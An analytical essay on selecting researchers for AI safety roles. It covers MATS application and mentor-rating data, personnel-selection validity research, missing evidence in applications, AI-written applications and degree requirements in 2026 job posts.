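MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* predicts mentors' ratings from several parts of the application, including the coding score, education, counts of relevant skills and, in the eighth and ninth cohorts, reviewers' scores. The predictions explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variance in ratings in the three cohorts, measured as the square of the correlation between predicted and actual ratings. MATS's summary gives the limit as about 25%, which is lower than its own figure of 34%.

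Some of that apparent success is luck. A regression finds the combination of predictors that best fits the people in the sample, even if the predictors are random numbers. With k useless predictors and n people, it explains k/(n − 1) of the variance on average. It isn't entirely clear from the analysis how many predictors the models had, but there were probably three to five in the seventh cohort and seven to nine in the others.

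| Cohort | Fellows | Variance explained | Expected by chance | After allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 57 | 8% | 5–9% | about 0 |
| Eighth | 67 | 34% | 11–14% | 23–26% |
| Ninth | 55 | 26% | 13–17% | 12–15% |

After the correction (adjusted R², in the last column), a limit of about a quarter of the variation is roughly right. In the seventh cohort, the application had no detectable predictive value, possibly because it had no reviewers' scores.

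Human reviewers' scores seem to be the most useful part of the application review. In the eighth and ninth cohorts, people read the applications and scored them for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety. In MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, these four scores alone explain 16% and 18% of the variance in mentors' ratings, compared with about 5% for a language model's simple count of skills. After allowing for chance, the human scores explain 12% in both cohorts.

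Twelve percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35, which is respectable by the standards of hiring research, particularly when range restriction has already weakened it. MATS concludes that applications can identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but that ranking the top fifth in fine detail is "largely guesswork". The first claim is plausible, but the data can't really show it, since the lowest-rated applicants were never admitted. The second seems right, because much of how a fellowship goes depends on the project and on how well the fellow and mentor work together, and neither exists yet when somebody reads the application.

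### References and publications

Employers told MATS that they rely most on calibrated references. The MATS data are of limited use for evaluating these references because they record where a referee works but not what the referee wrote.

Mentors ranked 19.6% of summer 2026 applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation, and 7.2% of the others, according to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*. The gap was smaller for every other kind of referee. But among applicants who reached the mentors, having a referee at an AI safety organisation alone predicted ranking only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.57). People with such referees have usually worked in the field already, so much of the gap may come from their experience rather than the reference.

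The evidence on later performance comes from only one cohort, the ninth. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that the 32 fellows with a referee at a safety organisation received an average mentor rating of 7.65, and the other 54 received 7.31. The difference could easily be chance in groups this small. Adding the referee's employer to the reviewers' four scores left the explained variance at 18.3%, so reviewers had apparently already taken into account whatever the employer indicates.

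The same data contain a larger gap in the other direction, which MATS doesn't discuss. Fellows with a referee from academic machine learning averaged 7.18, and those without one averaged 7.67. Yet in the following round, mentors ranked applicants with such referees more often than others (11.3% against 7.1%). Perhaps a professor's name helps some people get in who otherwise wouldn't. The gap could also be a coincidence, since there were seven kinds of referee to compare.

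This evidence doesn't show how much an employer should trust a detailed judgement from a colleague whose standards it knows. To find out, MATS would have to score the content of references and compare the scores with later ratings. It has records of both.

There is better evidence that publication record predicts further publications than that it predicts mentor ratings. MATS recommends keeping reviewers' scores for publication record, which it calls the most consistent signal across cohorts. But only two of the three cohorts with mentor ratings had such scores, and in the detailed analysis, no feature strongly predicts ratings in all three. In MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, models using the application predict whether a fellow goes on to publish with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78, and publication record contributes most where it is available.

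Those AUCs come from testing the models on the same people used to fit them. One model uses at least seven features for only 21 fellows, so it would fit a pattern even to noise. Fellows in the ninth cohort had also had only about six months to publish, and 14% had done so. It is still believable that people who have published tend to publish again, but this may reflect good habits, a helpful supervisor or a paper that was half finished before the fellowship began.

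### Mentors' ratings as a measure of success

All these comparisons treat the mentor's rating as the truth. Mentors score fellows on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and alignment with the programme's mission. They rarely rate someone as a superb experimenter who knows little about AI safety, though such a person could exist. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single underlying factor accounts for 60 to 69% of the variation in the four scores, compared with about 25% if the scores were unrelated.

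MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which one favourable impression raises every score. Another possible explanation is that good fellows are good at most things. The ratings alone can't distinguish between the two, but having a second mentor score the same fellow independently would help.

Fellows write a research plan during the programme, and reviewers' grades for it barely agree with mentors' ratings of the fellows. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 between the two in the seventh, eighth and ninth cohorts. The grades did not predict publications either, with correlations between −0.04 and 0.08. MATS prefers the mentors' ratings, which is reasonable because a mentor watches someone work for months while a reviewer reads one document. But if two assessments of the same person at the same time barely agree, it would be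 hard for an application form to predict either.

Personnel researchers often assume that two supervisors' ratings of the same worker correlate at about 0.60. If that holds for MATS mentors, even a perfect forecast of a fellow's true performance would explain only 60% of the variance in one mentor's ratings. A signal that explains 12% of the variance in those ratings would explain about 20% of the variance in true performance.

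The ratings are also a poor way to tell whether selection is improving. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports that average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from the sixth cohort to the ninth, and MATS infers that the quality of the applicant pool is the limiting factor. But mentors may compare each fellow with others they have known, in which case a stronger cohort would get the same ratings. The share of fellows rated 8 or higher rose from 25% in the eighth cohort to 40% in the ninth, when MATS introduced some central review. However, it had been 33% in the seventh, so the rise may be ordinary variation.

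Mentors mostly rate people they chose themselves, which could make their ratings generous. A rating at the end of a summer is also weak evidence of whether someone will be doing important research five years later. The ratings are still of some use, but a signal that fails to predict them may still predict something that matters.

### Interviews and tests in other jobs

Psychologists have studied hiring for about a century, with far larger samples than MATS's. For over two decades the standard reference was a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter, which ranked tests of general cognitive ability and samples of the work itself among the best predictors of job performance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that many of the summary's figures were too high. Their 2023 paper, *Revisiting the design of selection systems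 in light of new findings*, lists the old and new estimates side by side. In the table, the low end is the validity that about nine in ten settings would exceed.

| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
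| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers by the same rules. This format has about twice the validity of an ordinary conversation, though results vary a lot between settings. Work samples have lower validity on average, but slightly higher validity at the low end of their range. An employer who isn't confident of running interviews well might reasonably prefer a work sample.

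The estimates fell mainly because Sackett and colleagues corrected less for range restriction. Researchers usually correct for it by scaling up the observed correlation. In one earlier analysis of structured interviews, the observed correlation was 0.28. Correcting for unreliable ratings raised it to 0.37, and correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.51. The size of the second correction was based on studies in which employers tested applicants and followed up the ones they hired. But about 80% of the studies tested people who already had the job and had been hired on other grounds. Their scores vary nearly as much as applicants' scores do, so Sackett and colleagues thought a large correction was unjustified.

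Their criticism concerns workers hired without the test in question, so it doesn't apply to the argument about MATS, which gave reviewers the coding scores and admitted mostly people who had done well.

Ones and Viswesvaran (2023) objected in *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*. They defended correcting studies of current employees and denied that cognitive ability predicts much less than people had believed. They noted that cognitive tests show similar correlations in both kinds of study, which suggests similar amounts of restriction. Sackett and colleagues maintained in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"* that restriction among current employees is often negligible. Other critics accepted the premise but expected large restriction to be more common than Sackett and colleagues did, for instance when an employer had originally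 used something closely related to the test to hire people.

The disagreement matters most for cognitive tests. Sackett and colleagues cite a newer estimate that is lower still, at 0.23, so the plausible range is 0.23 to about 0.5. MATS now gives every applicant a 20-minute reasoning test, and these figures don't show whether that test is one of its best signals or a fairly weak one. The practical advice for interviews doesn't depend on the disagreement, because structured interviews predict performance much better than unstructured ones in both sets of estimates.

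Most of this research covers ordinary jobs with an established way of doing them, and performance in a research post may be harder to predict. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues studied students in American MD-PhD programmes, which train doctors to do research. None of the information about applicants, alone or in combination, predicted how students did in the programme or how much research they did later, even when comparing the top and bottom fifths. Brass and colleagues also report that, at two of the programmes, publications during the PhD didn't predict who ended up in a research-friendly workplace. These students had all passed a demanding selection, so range restriction applies here too, and where doctors choose to work depends on pay and family as well as talent. Even so, the results are discouraging for anyone hoping to pick future scientists from their records.

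The effective altruism group at the London School of Economics provides a much smaller example. The organisers of its introductory fellowship were short of time, so they interviewed applicants in groups of four to six. Each group discussed an article and worked through an estimation problem while a facilitator took notes. The organisers accepted about 40% of applicants. Fellows who scored one standard deviation higher in the interview scored, on average, 0.74 standard deviations higher for discussion during the fellowship. The organisers' ratings of written answers for altruism, career prospects, open-mindedness and commitment did not predict overall performance.

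The group interview was in effect a work sample, because fellows spent the programme discussing articles. This agrees with Sackett and colleagues' finding that methods close to the job tend to predict best. But there were few fellows, and the facilitators who scored the interviews may have been the same people who later scored the discussions. If so, applicants who impressed them in the interview would probably still impress them later. Leading a discussion is also very different from doing research.

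### What a typical validity means for able applicants

Employers rarely use one method alone. Across every possible combination of up to five common methods, Sackett and colleagues found an average validity of 0.47, down from 0.51 with the older figures. So a well-run selection process might reach nearly 0.5, compared with about 0.35 for the MATS reviewers' scores among people already admitted.

Suppose an employer accepts the top tenth of applicants by score, and both scores and later performance are normally distributed. If it chose the same number at random, it would accept 10% of the applicants in the top tenth by performance. With a validity of 0.35 it would accept about 24% of them, and with 0.50 about 32%, so it would still reject more than two thirds of the best applicants.

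Accepted applicants are still good on the whole. They perform about 0.6 standard deviations better than the average applicant at a validity of 0.35, and nearly 0.9 better at 0.50. An employer looking at them would have good reason to be pleased with its process.

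## Why able candidates can lack visible evidence

Some able candidates whom employers reject did badly on a test or in an interview, but many others gave evaluators very little evidence of their ability. A missing signal is evidence that an application lacks, even though the candidate may have the ability it would show. A failed coding test is instead a bad signal, which counts against the candidate to some extent because they had a chance to show skill and didn't. A candidate with no published paper may have tried to write one and failed, or may never have had a supervisor, a computing budget or a free summer.

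### When a gap counts against someone

A missing paper is evidence against a candidate only if able people in the same position would be more likely than others to have one. By Bayes' rule, an evaluator should multiply the odds that the candidate is able by

P(no paper | able) / P(no paper | not able)

Let o be the share of people who have had a chance to write a paper, a the share of able people who write one when they get the chance, and b the same share for everyone else. If opportunity is unrelated to ability, able people are (1 − oa) / (1 − ob) times as likely as others to have no paper. Having no paper multiplies the odds that someone is able by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged and a lower ratio reduces them. The ratio gets closer to 1 as opportunities get rarer.

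Suppose 10% of applicants are able, a is 60% and b is 10%. The table compares 1,000 doctoral students in machine learning, who have all had a chance to write a paper, with 1,000 career changers, of whom one in ten has had that chance.

| | Doctoral students | Career changers |
|---|---|---|
| Able, with a paper | 60 | 6 |
| Able, no paper | 40 | 94 |
| Not able, with a paper | 90 | 9 |
| Not able, no paper | 810 | 891 |
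| Share able among those with a paper | 40% | 40% |
| Share able among those without | 4.7% | 9.5% |

Having a paper is equally strong evidence of ability in both groups. Not having one halves the chance that a doctoral student is able but hardly changes it for a career changer. An evaluator who treats the two groups as one would give everyone without a paper a 7.3% chance of being able, which is too high for the students and too low for the career changers.

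Unfortunately, correcting that mistake doesn't get the career changers in. If enough applicants have papers to fill the places, an employer with no other evidence should choose them, since 40% is far better than 9.5%. The employer then rejects 94 of the 100 able career changers without having reasoned badly at any point. (In practice, supervisors offer chances to people who seem promising, so a lack of opportunity may itself be weak evidence about ability.)

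The selection process can also create gaps in an applicant's file. In the summer 2026 round of MATS, mentors ranked 11.5% of applicants with two referees on file and 0.7% of the 412 with none. But MATS notes that applicants it removed early often never supplied references, so rejection probably caused many of these gaps.

### Where the gaps come from

Producing evidence usually takes unpaid time. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* describes people who study for a long time, often alongside a job or a degree, before they are good enough to get a grant to do so. The writer had taken financial risks to get there and expected that people who were more cautious, and who might suit safety work well, would save up for years or decide they weren't good enough. Experiments on AI models also need computing power and someone who can suggest a manageable question. Universities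 and companies provide both, mostly to people they have already selected.

People have even less spare time later in their careers. According to *Why it's so hard to get experienced senior managers for EA*, good senior managers rarely have time to follow long online discussions or take six weeks off. Never having taken a course on AI risk is therefore weak evidence that a busy manager lacks interest in it, though it would be stronger evidence for a student.

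Some candidates have done the work but can't show it. Engineers usually have to leave their code behind when they leave a company, and people who did security work for a government may not even be able to describe it. In AI safety, sharing work can also seem risky. In 2023, a programmer hoping to enter the field worried that any good idea they posted to prove their ability might also help someone build more powerful AI.

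Application forms also leave out a good deal. Chan (2023), in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, lists research taste, project management, motivation and executive function (roughly, the ability to organise oneself) as important in research but rarely visible on a CV. He adds that first-round readers for Berkeley's doctoral programme in AI were expected to spend only about ten minutes on each application. A MATS mentor who sets applicants a ten-hour task says it reveals far more than their CVs, and that many of the people selected through it look mediocre on paper.

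*Against job boards* makes a similar complaint about forms but proposes meeting candidates in person, arguing that fifteen minutes can reveal integrity, confidence and quick thinking. The research on other jobs gives some reason to doubt this, since unstructured interviews were among the weaker predictors of performance.

Finally, some able people never apply, so an analysis of applicants can't count them. Chan was often surprised that people didn't apply for jobs they were clearly qualified for, at organisations that would have liked to hire them. He had met a few people who gave up on AI safety after the training programmes MATS and REMIX turned them down, and far too many who were scared off by a single bad conversation with a well-known researcher.

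The wording of a job advertisement affects who applies. In the discussion of Emily Marais's *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, the hiring manager Ben West described the drawbacks of different ways to attract highly skilled generalists. Calling the job "senior" puts off talented young people. Inviting anyone who can do a task tends to test self-confidence, while inviting only people who have done it before excludes those who could learn. Asking trusted contacts for names works, but limits his hires to his own circle.

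MATS reports that rejected applicants who reapply do better than first-time applicants, mostly because more of them pass the early stages. The gap is much smaller among those who reach the mentors. Reapplicants may have learned to present themselves better or become better researchers, or perhaps only the more promising ones reapply. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Experienced people from other fields

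In 2026, interviewers spoke with 18 professionals trying to enter AI safety and 7 leaders and recruiters already in the field. The professionals had worked for an average of 15 years in areas such as technology, law, government and healthcare. They had plenty of evidence of what they could do, but employers were often looking for something else, a problem the interviewers call signal mismatch.

Five people on the hiring side described questions about values that mainly tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended and whether they knew the vocabulary. Three organisations had trouble judging credentials from outside the field. Even a doctorate may mean little to an evaluator who doesn't know the subject. Nine candidates didn't know which signals mattered. One, who had ten years of experience in product development, was advised to show initiative by building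 something, but nobody could say what sort of project would count. An employer also asked a talent-matching organisation to screen for taste, judgement and a unique online presence without defining any of them.

Evaluators can also misinterpret the evidence they have. Several people in AI safety told a public health worker with more than 20 years' experience that former government staff are too rigid and rule-bound. The worker replied that public health staff constantly make decisions about new problems with too little information, which seems like decent preparation for AI safety work.

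The MATS figures are consistent with mismatch. MATS says it looks for people traditional pipelines might overlook, including technical researchers with no machine learning experience. Yet in summer 2026 it gave lower scores to research from distant fields, and mentors ranked 4.4% of applicants with a referee from an industry outside AI, compared with 9.2% of other applicants. MATS suggests that applicants with such referees may cluster in tracks with low success rates or be less focused on safety. Either could explain the gap even if nobody misjudged them.

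Employers also have reasons to value familiarity with the field. A new colleague who already knows the debates needs less explanation and can move between roles more easily, and someone who has been involved for a long time may be less likely to leave for better pay. Some hiring managers are wary of senior outsiders because they have hired them before and it went badly. One organisation in the interviews found that candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly poorly in work trials, while somebody with a less obvious background excelled. This supports both the employers' distrust of outside CVs and the candidates' complaint that people get through for the wrong reasons.

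These interviews are better evidence that applicants run into difficulties than that strong candidates are wrongly rejected. Most of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article by the same interviewers, so people with a grievance may be overrepresented. Many had backgrounds in operations, policy or communications and weren't applying to do research. Nobody knows how well the rejected ones would have done the work.

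### Two researchers with poor early records

Lawrence Chan and Beth Barnes have both published lists of their setbacks. Chan started university unable to code and without a strong background in mathematics. The organiser of a 2015 workshop told him he was probably not good enough at mathematics to contribute to AI safety. He applied for internships at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018 and was rejected both times without an interview. Reviewers harshly criticised the first draft of his first paper. He became depressed during his doctorate, and in January 2022 he took leave to work at Redwood Research. About a year later, he was on the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and over twelve months had contributed to at least five papers he was proud of.

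Barnes, who led that evaluations team (it later became METR), had a worse record. In her addendum to Chan's post, she says she barely passed parts of her computer science degree. She spent most of a research internship stuck on a bug she had introduced herself, and concluded that she wasn't suited to technical research. No big technology company interviewed her for an internship. An AI lab declined to extend her fixed-term role and offered her a very junior operations job instead, and on two other occasions a manager could have kept working with her and chose not to. She later got into a machine learning bootcamp despite probably scoring below its usual threshold on the coding test. Working in pairs there, she found that she wasn't much slower than people with a reputation for being good.

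Missing evidence explains only part of this. When OpenAI rejected Chan without an interview, it had seen little more than a form. Barnes's managers had watched her work for months, so they had fairly strong negative evidence, which may have been accurate at the time. She later learned to avoid software libraries she didn't understand, and she may have found work that suited her better. An employer can judge a candidate's current work correctly and still be wrong about how good the candidate will become.

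Barnes has since had to make such judgements herself and says she was very uncertain in most cases, even after extended work trials. She wanted to know how fast people would improve, which is harder to judge than their current ability. Their results also seemed to depend on whether they came into the office and how much attention she gave them. Some of the people she let go had better technical skills than she thinks she had at their age.

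Stories like these show that people with many rejections can still have good careers, but not how often they do. Chan could tell his story because it ended well, and people who had the same setbacks and then left the field are unlikely to appear in a post about it. Even if only 5% of people with such records would become good researchers, there would still be several of these stories, and employers would still be right to reject most people with those records.

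A better check covers everyone an evaluator met, including people who didn't go on to succeed. An anonymous senior researcher did something like this for Chan's post, listing 60 junior people who already cared about AI safety when they met. The researcher scored each person's promise at that meeting and again with hindsight, on a ten-point scale. The average change was only 0.05 points, so the first impressions weren't biased overall. But the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37, which is large when most scores fall between 5 and 8. The two people who now look most promising had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

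The researcher reconstructed the first impressions years later, and knowing how people turned out may have made those impressions look better than they were. Later promise also isn't quite the same as ability, since having a good mentor would make someone look more promising. But the list is more useful than a collection of success stories because it also includes people who didn't turn out to be promising.

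### Applications written with AI

For someone with no papers or well-known referees, a thoughtful written answer may be the best evidence available. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* is by an applicant who had published in mathematics and automated planning but had no machine learning on their CV. Two other safety fellowships had rejected the applicant before OpenAI's safety team offered an interview, which the applicant thought was mainly because of an essay. Such essays used to be informative partly because they were hard to produce, but language models have made them easy to produce.

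*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured the effect on Freelancer.com, where people bid for small jobs and attach a short proposal. It covered about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. A language model scored proposals on nine criteria, with double weight on the five that measured how closely the proposal engaged with the specific job. Proposals that the worker had copied from an earlier application got no credit for tailoring.

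Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a proposal one standard deviation more closely tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. Workers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it more closely and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. A tailored proposal was therefore a rough sign of a conscientious worker, although the average proposal took only a minute and a half to write. From March 2024, the same improvement was worth about $15, and more tailored proposals no longer predicted better work. Among proposals written with the site's AI tool, those that took longer were less tailored.

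Galdin and Silbert then modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if written proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures probably don't transfer to AI safety. Employers on the site had little else to go on, since the visible facts about workers explained only about 3% of the variation in ability, whereas a fellowship also has tests and interviews. Better workers also tended to have higher costs, which hurt them once competition was mostly about price, but fellowships don't take bids.

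In a second study, *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) tracked what employers actually did in the months around April 2023, when the same site gave some of its members the AI writing tool. Weaker writers gained the most. The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%, while the correlation between replies and the worker's reputation score on the site rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, pay or job completion, at least in the first few months. But they point out that relying on reputation may favour established workers over newcomers, who have none.

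AI safety employers now receive many applications that appear to be partly written by AI. In the summer 2026 round, detection software flagged at least one answer as AI-written for 772 of 2,104 applicants, or 37%, according to MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*. It flagged about half the answers to technical governance questions. On the one question that nearly everybody answered, mentors later ranked 5.1% of the people it flagged and 9.7% of those it didn't. MATS can't tell whether reviewers marked the flagged answers down or the answers were worse. The detector also makes mistakes, especially with people who write in a second language and use AI only to edit, so a strict ban could lead employers to miss more strong candidates. A language model did the first scoring, so some answers may have been rejected before any person read them.

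An honest CV that fits the job well now looks much like a fabricated one. Recruiters interviewed in 2026 described CVs that matched the job description too closely to be genuine, and one had spoken to applicants who couldn't discuss the experience on their own CVs. This is happening well beyond AI safety. Fortune (2025) quotes a former talent director at a venture capital firm on companies that suddenly received four to five times as many applications as a month earlier, most with nearly identical CVs.

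Able researchers who write awkward English also benefit, because they can now hand in clear prose, and employers on Freelancer.com didn't seem to pay extra for good general writing anyway. But if evaluators respond by relying more on references and track records, candidates who lack those will be worse off than before.

### Publishing work to get noticed

The usual advice to newcomers is to do some work in public. *Your goal isn't really to get a job*, by an adviser at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, summarises this as "get good, be known". It recommends writing blog posts, sharing code on GitHub or running an event, partly because criticism helps people improve. *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* gives similar advice from Apollo Research, which tests AI models. It says that anyone who wants a job in evaluations should do some evaluations and put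 them online.

A commenter on the 80,000 Hours post no longer thinks that when one candidate gains attention, another must lose out. The commenter argued that employers start out pessimistic about applicants and may prefer one person they know is very good to several who are probably better but hard to check. If they could choose only from the second group, they might hire nobody. If so, visible work can fill a post that would otherwise stay open.

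Marais followed most of the standard advice for six months. She redesigned web pages for two AI safety organisations without pay, took courses and treated her paid work as a side project. By June 2026 she had promising leads but no contract. People kept telling her to write publicly, which she thought was a poor use of time for an operations specialist, for example. She had also heard of people being exploited because they cared about the cause and needed unpaid work to get paid work. Another commenter asked whether the field was selecting people who could afford a long period of uncertainty. Some advice does seem to assume that its readers can. *Stop applying and get to work* suggests offering useful help for free, and its writer had support from a charity that provides free or cheap food and lodging.

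West, the hiring manager, shared Marais's doubts about writing. He would rather see candidates prove themselves at the kind of work they want to do, which for most jobs isn't writing. Researchers often do have to write, because explaining results is part of their job, so the objection is weaker for them than for web designers.

Public work is still arguably the easiest fair evidence for candidates to provide. Anyone with an internet connection can post it without a famous supervisor or a friend at the right organisation. The same project can support every application, whereas candidates usually have to write new essays for each one. Employers can look at the work itself instead of guessing from the name of a university. A reference from a trusted colleague may be more informative, but a newcomer can't get one through a few weekends of hard work.

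AI is weakening this evidence as well. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Tom MacWright on applications that link to an AI-generated portfolio, which links to AI-generated projects on GitHub. MacWright learned only which tools these applicants used. A project is probably still useful evidence if the candidate can explain why they ran one experiment and not another, but finding that out takes a conversation, so public work now takes somewhat more effort to check.

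Judging candidates by their public work also favors people who have free time and are allowed to publish. A parent with a full-time job, or an engineer whose contract forbids publishing, is unlikely to have an impressive GitHub page, however able they are. An employer can sensibly give credit for good public work, but should hold its absence against candidates only if they had a real chance to produce some.

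## Degree requirements and what they are for

An employer might require a degree because studying taught the candidate something useful, because only a fairly able person could have finished the course, or because a reviewer can check for a degree in a second and so reject many applications quickly. What would make the requirement unnecessary depends on the reason for it.

### Training, signalling and filtering

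A PhD student in machine learning spends several years choosing questions, running experiments and learning from a supervisor's criticism. AI safety employers are short of people who can teach these skills, so they have good reason to want candidates who have already learned them. But some people learn them without a PhD, for example by working as research engineers. The MATS Residency, which opened applications in August 2026, is another route, and supports researchers for six to 24 months while they pursue an ambitious research agenda. Employers that care about training should therefore look for research skill and treat a PhD as one piece of evidence for it.

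In 1973 the economist Michael Spence used a model to show that a degree could be useful to employers even if it taught nothing. In the model, employers can see education but not ability, and education costs able people less, perhaps because they finish sooner or find the work less miserable. Suppose an able worker is worth $200,000 to an employer and any other worker $100,000. A degree costs an able person $60,000 in fees, effort and lost earnings, and anyone else $120,000. Employers pay $200,000 to people with the degree and $100,000 to those without it.

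Getting the degree raises anyone's pay by $100,000. Able people get it, because they come out $40,000 ahead, and the others don't, because they would lose $20,000. Employers then find that all the graduates are able and nobody else is, so they have no reason to change what they pay. In general, the degree sorts people correctly when

cost to able people < extra pay < cost to everyone else

This sorting can be wasteful. If nobody could get a degree, employers would pay everyone the average, which is $150,000 if half of all workers are able. With degrees, able workers keep only $140,000 after paying for theirs, and the others earn $100,000, so everyone is worse off. Able workers still get the degree because employers would pay them only $100,000 without it. If only one worker in ten is able, the average is $110,000, so degrees leave able workers better off and everyone else worse off.

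The model's condition that a degree costs stronger candidates less could easily fail in AI safety, because they may give up the most pay by studying. The full-time alignment post in Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* pays $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Someone who could get that job today would give up more than a million dollars by doing a four-year PhD first, while a weaker candidate would give up an ordinary salary. The stronger candidate may still find the PhD easier, but it isn't obviously cheaper for them. Costs also depend on things other than ability. An able person with children to support might face the $120,000 cost in the example, skip the degree, and look to employers exactly like a weak candidate.

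If a degree is only a signal, an employer can drop the requirement once it has an easier way to learn the same thing, such as a work test.

Even a poor signal can save reviewers a lot of reading. Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 100 are able. Of the 300 with a PhD, 45 are able (15%), and of the 700 without one, 55 are (8%). At five minutes per application, requiring a PhD cuts the reading from 83 hours to 25, but it rejects 55 of the 100 able applicants. Rejecting 700 applications at random would lose about 70 able applicants, so the filter does better than chance. The 45 able people who remain are enough for an employer with one post to fill, but not for a fellowship with 60 places. The case for filtering also weakens as reading takes less of reviewers' time. A language model can read all 1,000 applications, as MATS's did for its first gate, and if it judges them at least as well as the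 PhD rule would, the rule is no longer needed.

Employers in the United States seem to have started filtering by degree partly because degrees became common. *Skills-Based Hiring* (Sigelman, Fuller and Martin, 2024) reports that the share of Americans who had graduated from college rose from 8% in 1960 to 38% in 2022. It argues that employers began to demand degrees for jobs whose tasks hadn't changed, "simply because they could". Spence's model explains part of this less cynically. When nearly every able person has a degree, lacking one is stronger evidence against a candidate than it was when degrees were less common.

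### What employers asked for in 2026

A strict degree requirement excludes everyone who lacks the degree. Adding "or equivalent experience" lets them be considered, but a reviewer then has to decide what counts as equivalent, which takes longer than checking for a degree. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) all advertised safety research posts in 2026 without a strict degree requirement, though they were often stricter about other things.

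Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) requires at least a bachelor's degree in computer science or a related software field, or equivalent practical experience. It also requires three years in software development or machine learning and some experience of working with research teams, with no alternative to either. In their description of the team's jobs from the same month, Farquhar and Shah don't mention degrees. They say some roles depend more on engineering skill and don't need an experienced researcher.

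For a much more senior post on the safety training of Gemini, Google's main AI model, DeepMind (2026) asked for a PhD, six years of work on machine learning and language models, and at least one paper in a machine learning conference or journal. It accepted equivalent practical experience instead of the PhD, but candidates still needed the paper.

Anthropic's alignment job post seems to contradict itself. It requires "at least a Bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience", but also lists education credentials among the things candidates don't need. Probably the degree line is standard text for every full-time job there and the team wrote the rest. Anthropic has since loosened the standard text slightly, and by October it accepted any equivalent combination of education, training and experience.

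Anthropic tells applicants to its Fellows Program that they don't need a PhD, previous machine learning experience or published papers. In January, it required them to be fluent in Python, be available full-time for four months, and have permission to work in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. It did not help applicants get visas. A talented self-taught programmer in Nairobi would probably have had more trouble getting a work permit than getting by without a degree.

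Anthropic is more interested in PhDs when it recruits from the humanities and social sciences. Its *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* role is for people who have or are finishing a PhD in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy or law, or who have equivalent research experience. These fellows test and improve how AI models reason about questions that have no single checkable answer. The PhD may matter more here because an employer has no quick test for a good argument in ethics, as it does for an engineer's code, and so has to rely on the judgment of a university that watched the candidate for years.

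Anthropic's Residency for experienced outsiders doesn't require a machine learning background, but it does require a record of leading ambitious technical work. Anthropic gives residents time for self-study because it doesn't expect them to arrive as experts. An earlier version was aimed at less experienced people. In *Resident*, which was online in April 2024, Anthropic invited people with "non-traditional backgrounds" who wanted to break into the field. A physics professor would suit either version, but a talented 24-year-old without a degree would have had a much better chance with the earlier one.

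UK AISI asks for finished work instead of degrees. UK AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, for its model transparency team, which studies whether people can still monitor AI systems reliably, requires a track record of relevant, high-quality work, such as papers, blog posts or "other publicly visible contributions". UK AISI's *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist* requires a year of professional Python programming and at least one substantial completed project in AI safety or security, with experiments on leading language models. First-author papers at top conferences are only desirable. This is fairer to self-taught people than a degree requirement, but it may be harder on career changers, such as a physicist with a PhD who can't show the last ten years of work because it is classified.

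Nonprofits have long hired people without PhDs. An old informal count, based mostly on websites and LinkedIn profiles, found that one in eight research staff at Redwood Research had started a PhD. The figure was 5 of 11 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which then worked mainly on mathematical theory, and half at the Alignment Research Center. These were tiny organisations, and the person who did the count warned that they might be unusual.

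Some candidates may never see the words "or equivalent". A job board copied Google's *Senior Research Scientist, Frontier AI, DeepMind* (2026), which isn't a safety role, and labelled it "Degree Required: PhD", although Google accepts equivalent practical experience. Candidates without a PhD who search the board by education level could miss the job. Google also uses AI tools to help assess applicants, and outsiders can't tell how well those tools recognise equivalent experience.

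### The argument about PhDs at DeepMind

DeepMind used to have a reputation for caring more about credentials than other AI companies. In 2022 several safety researchers argued online about whether it was deserved. Rohin Shah, who worked there and now leads its safety team, didn't know where the reputation came from. He thought the company would happily hire self-taught people as research engineers, though probably not as research scientists, and that its interviews tested skills. But he admitted that DeepMind couldn't interview everyone, so it might be rejecting self-taught engineers before they could show what they knew. A recommendation from him would get someone an interview, and so would a good enough blog post about a machine learning project.

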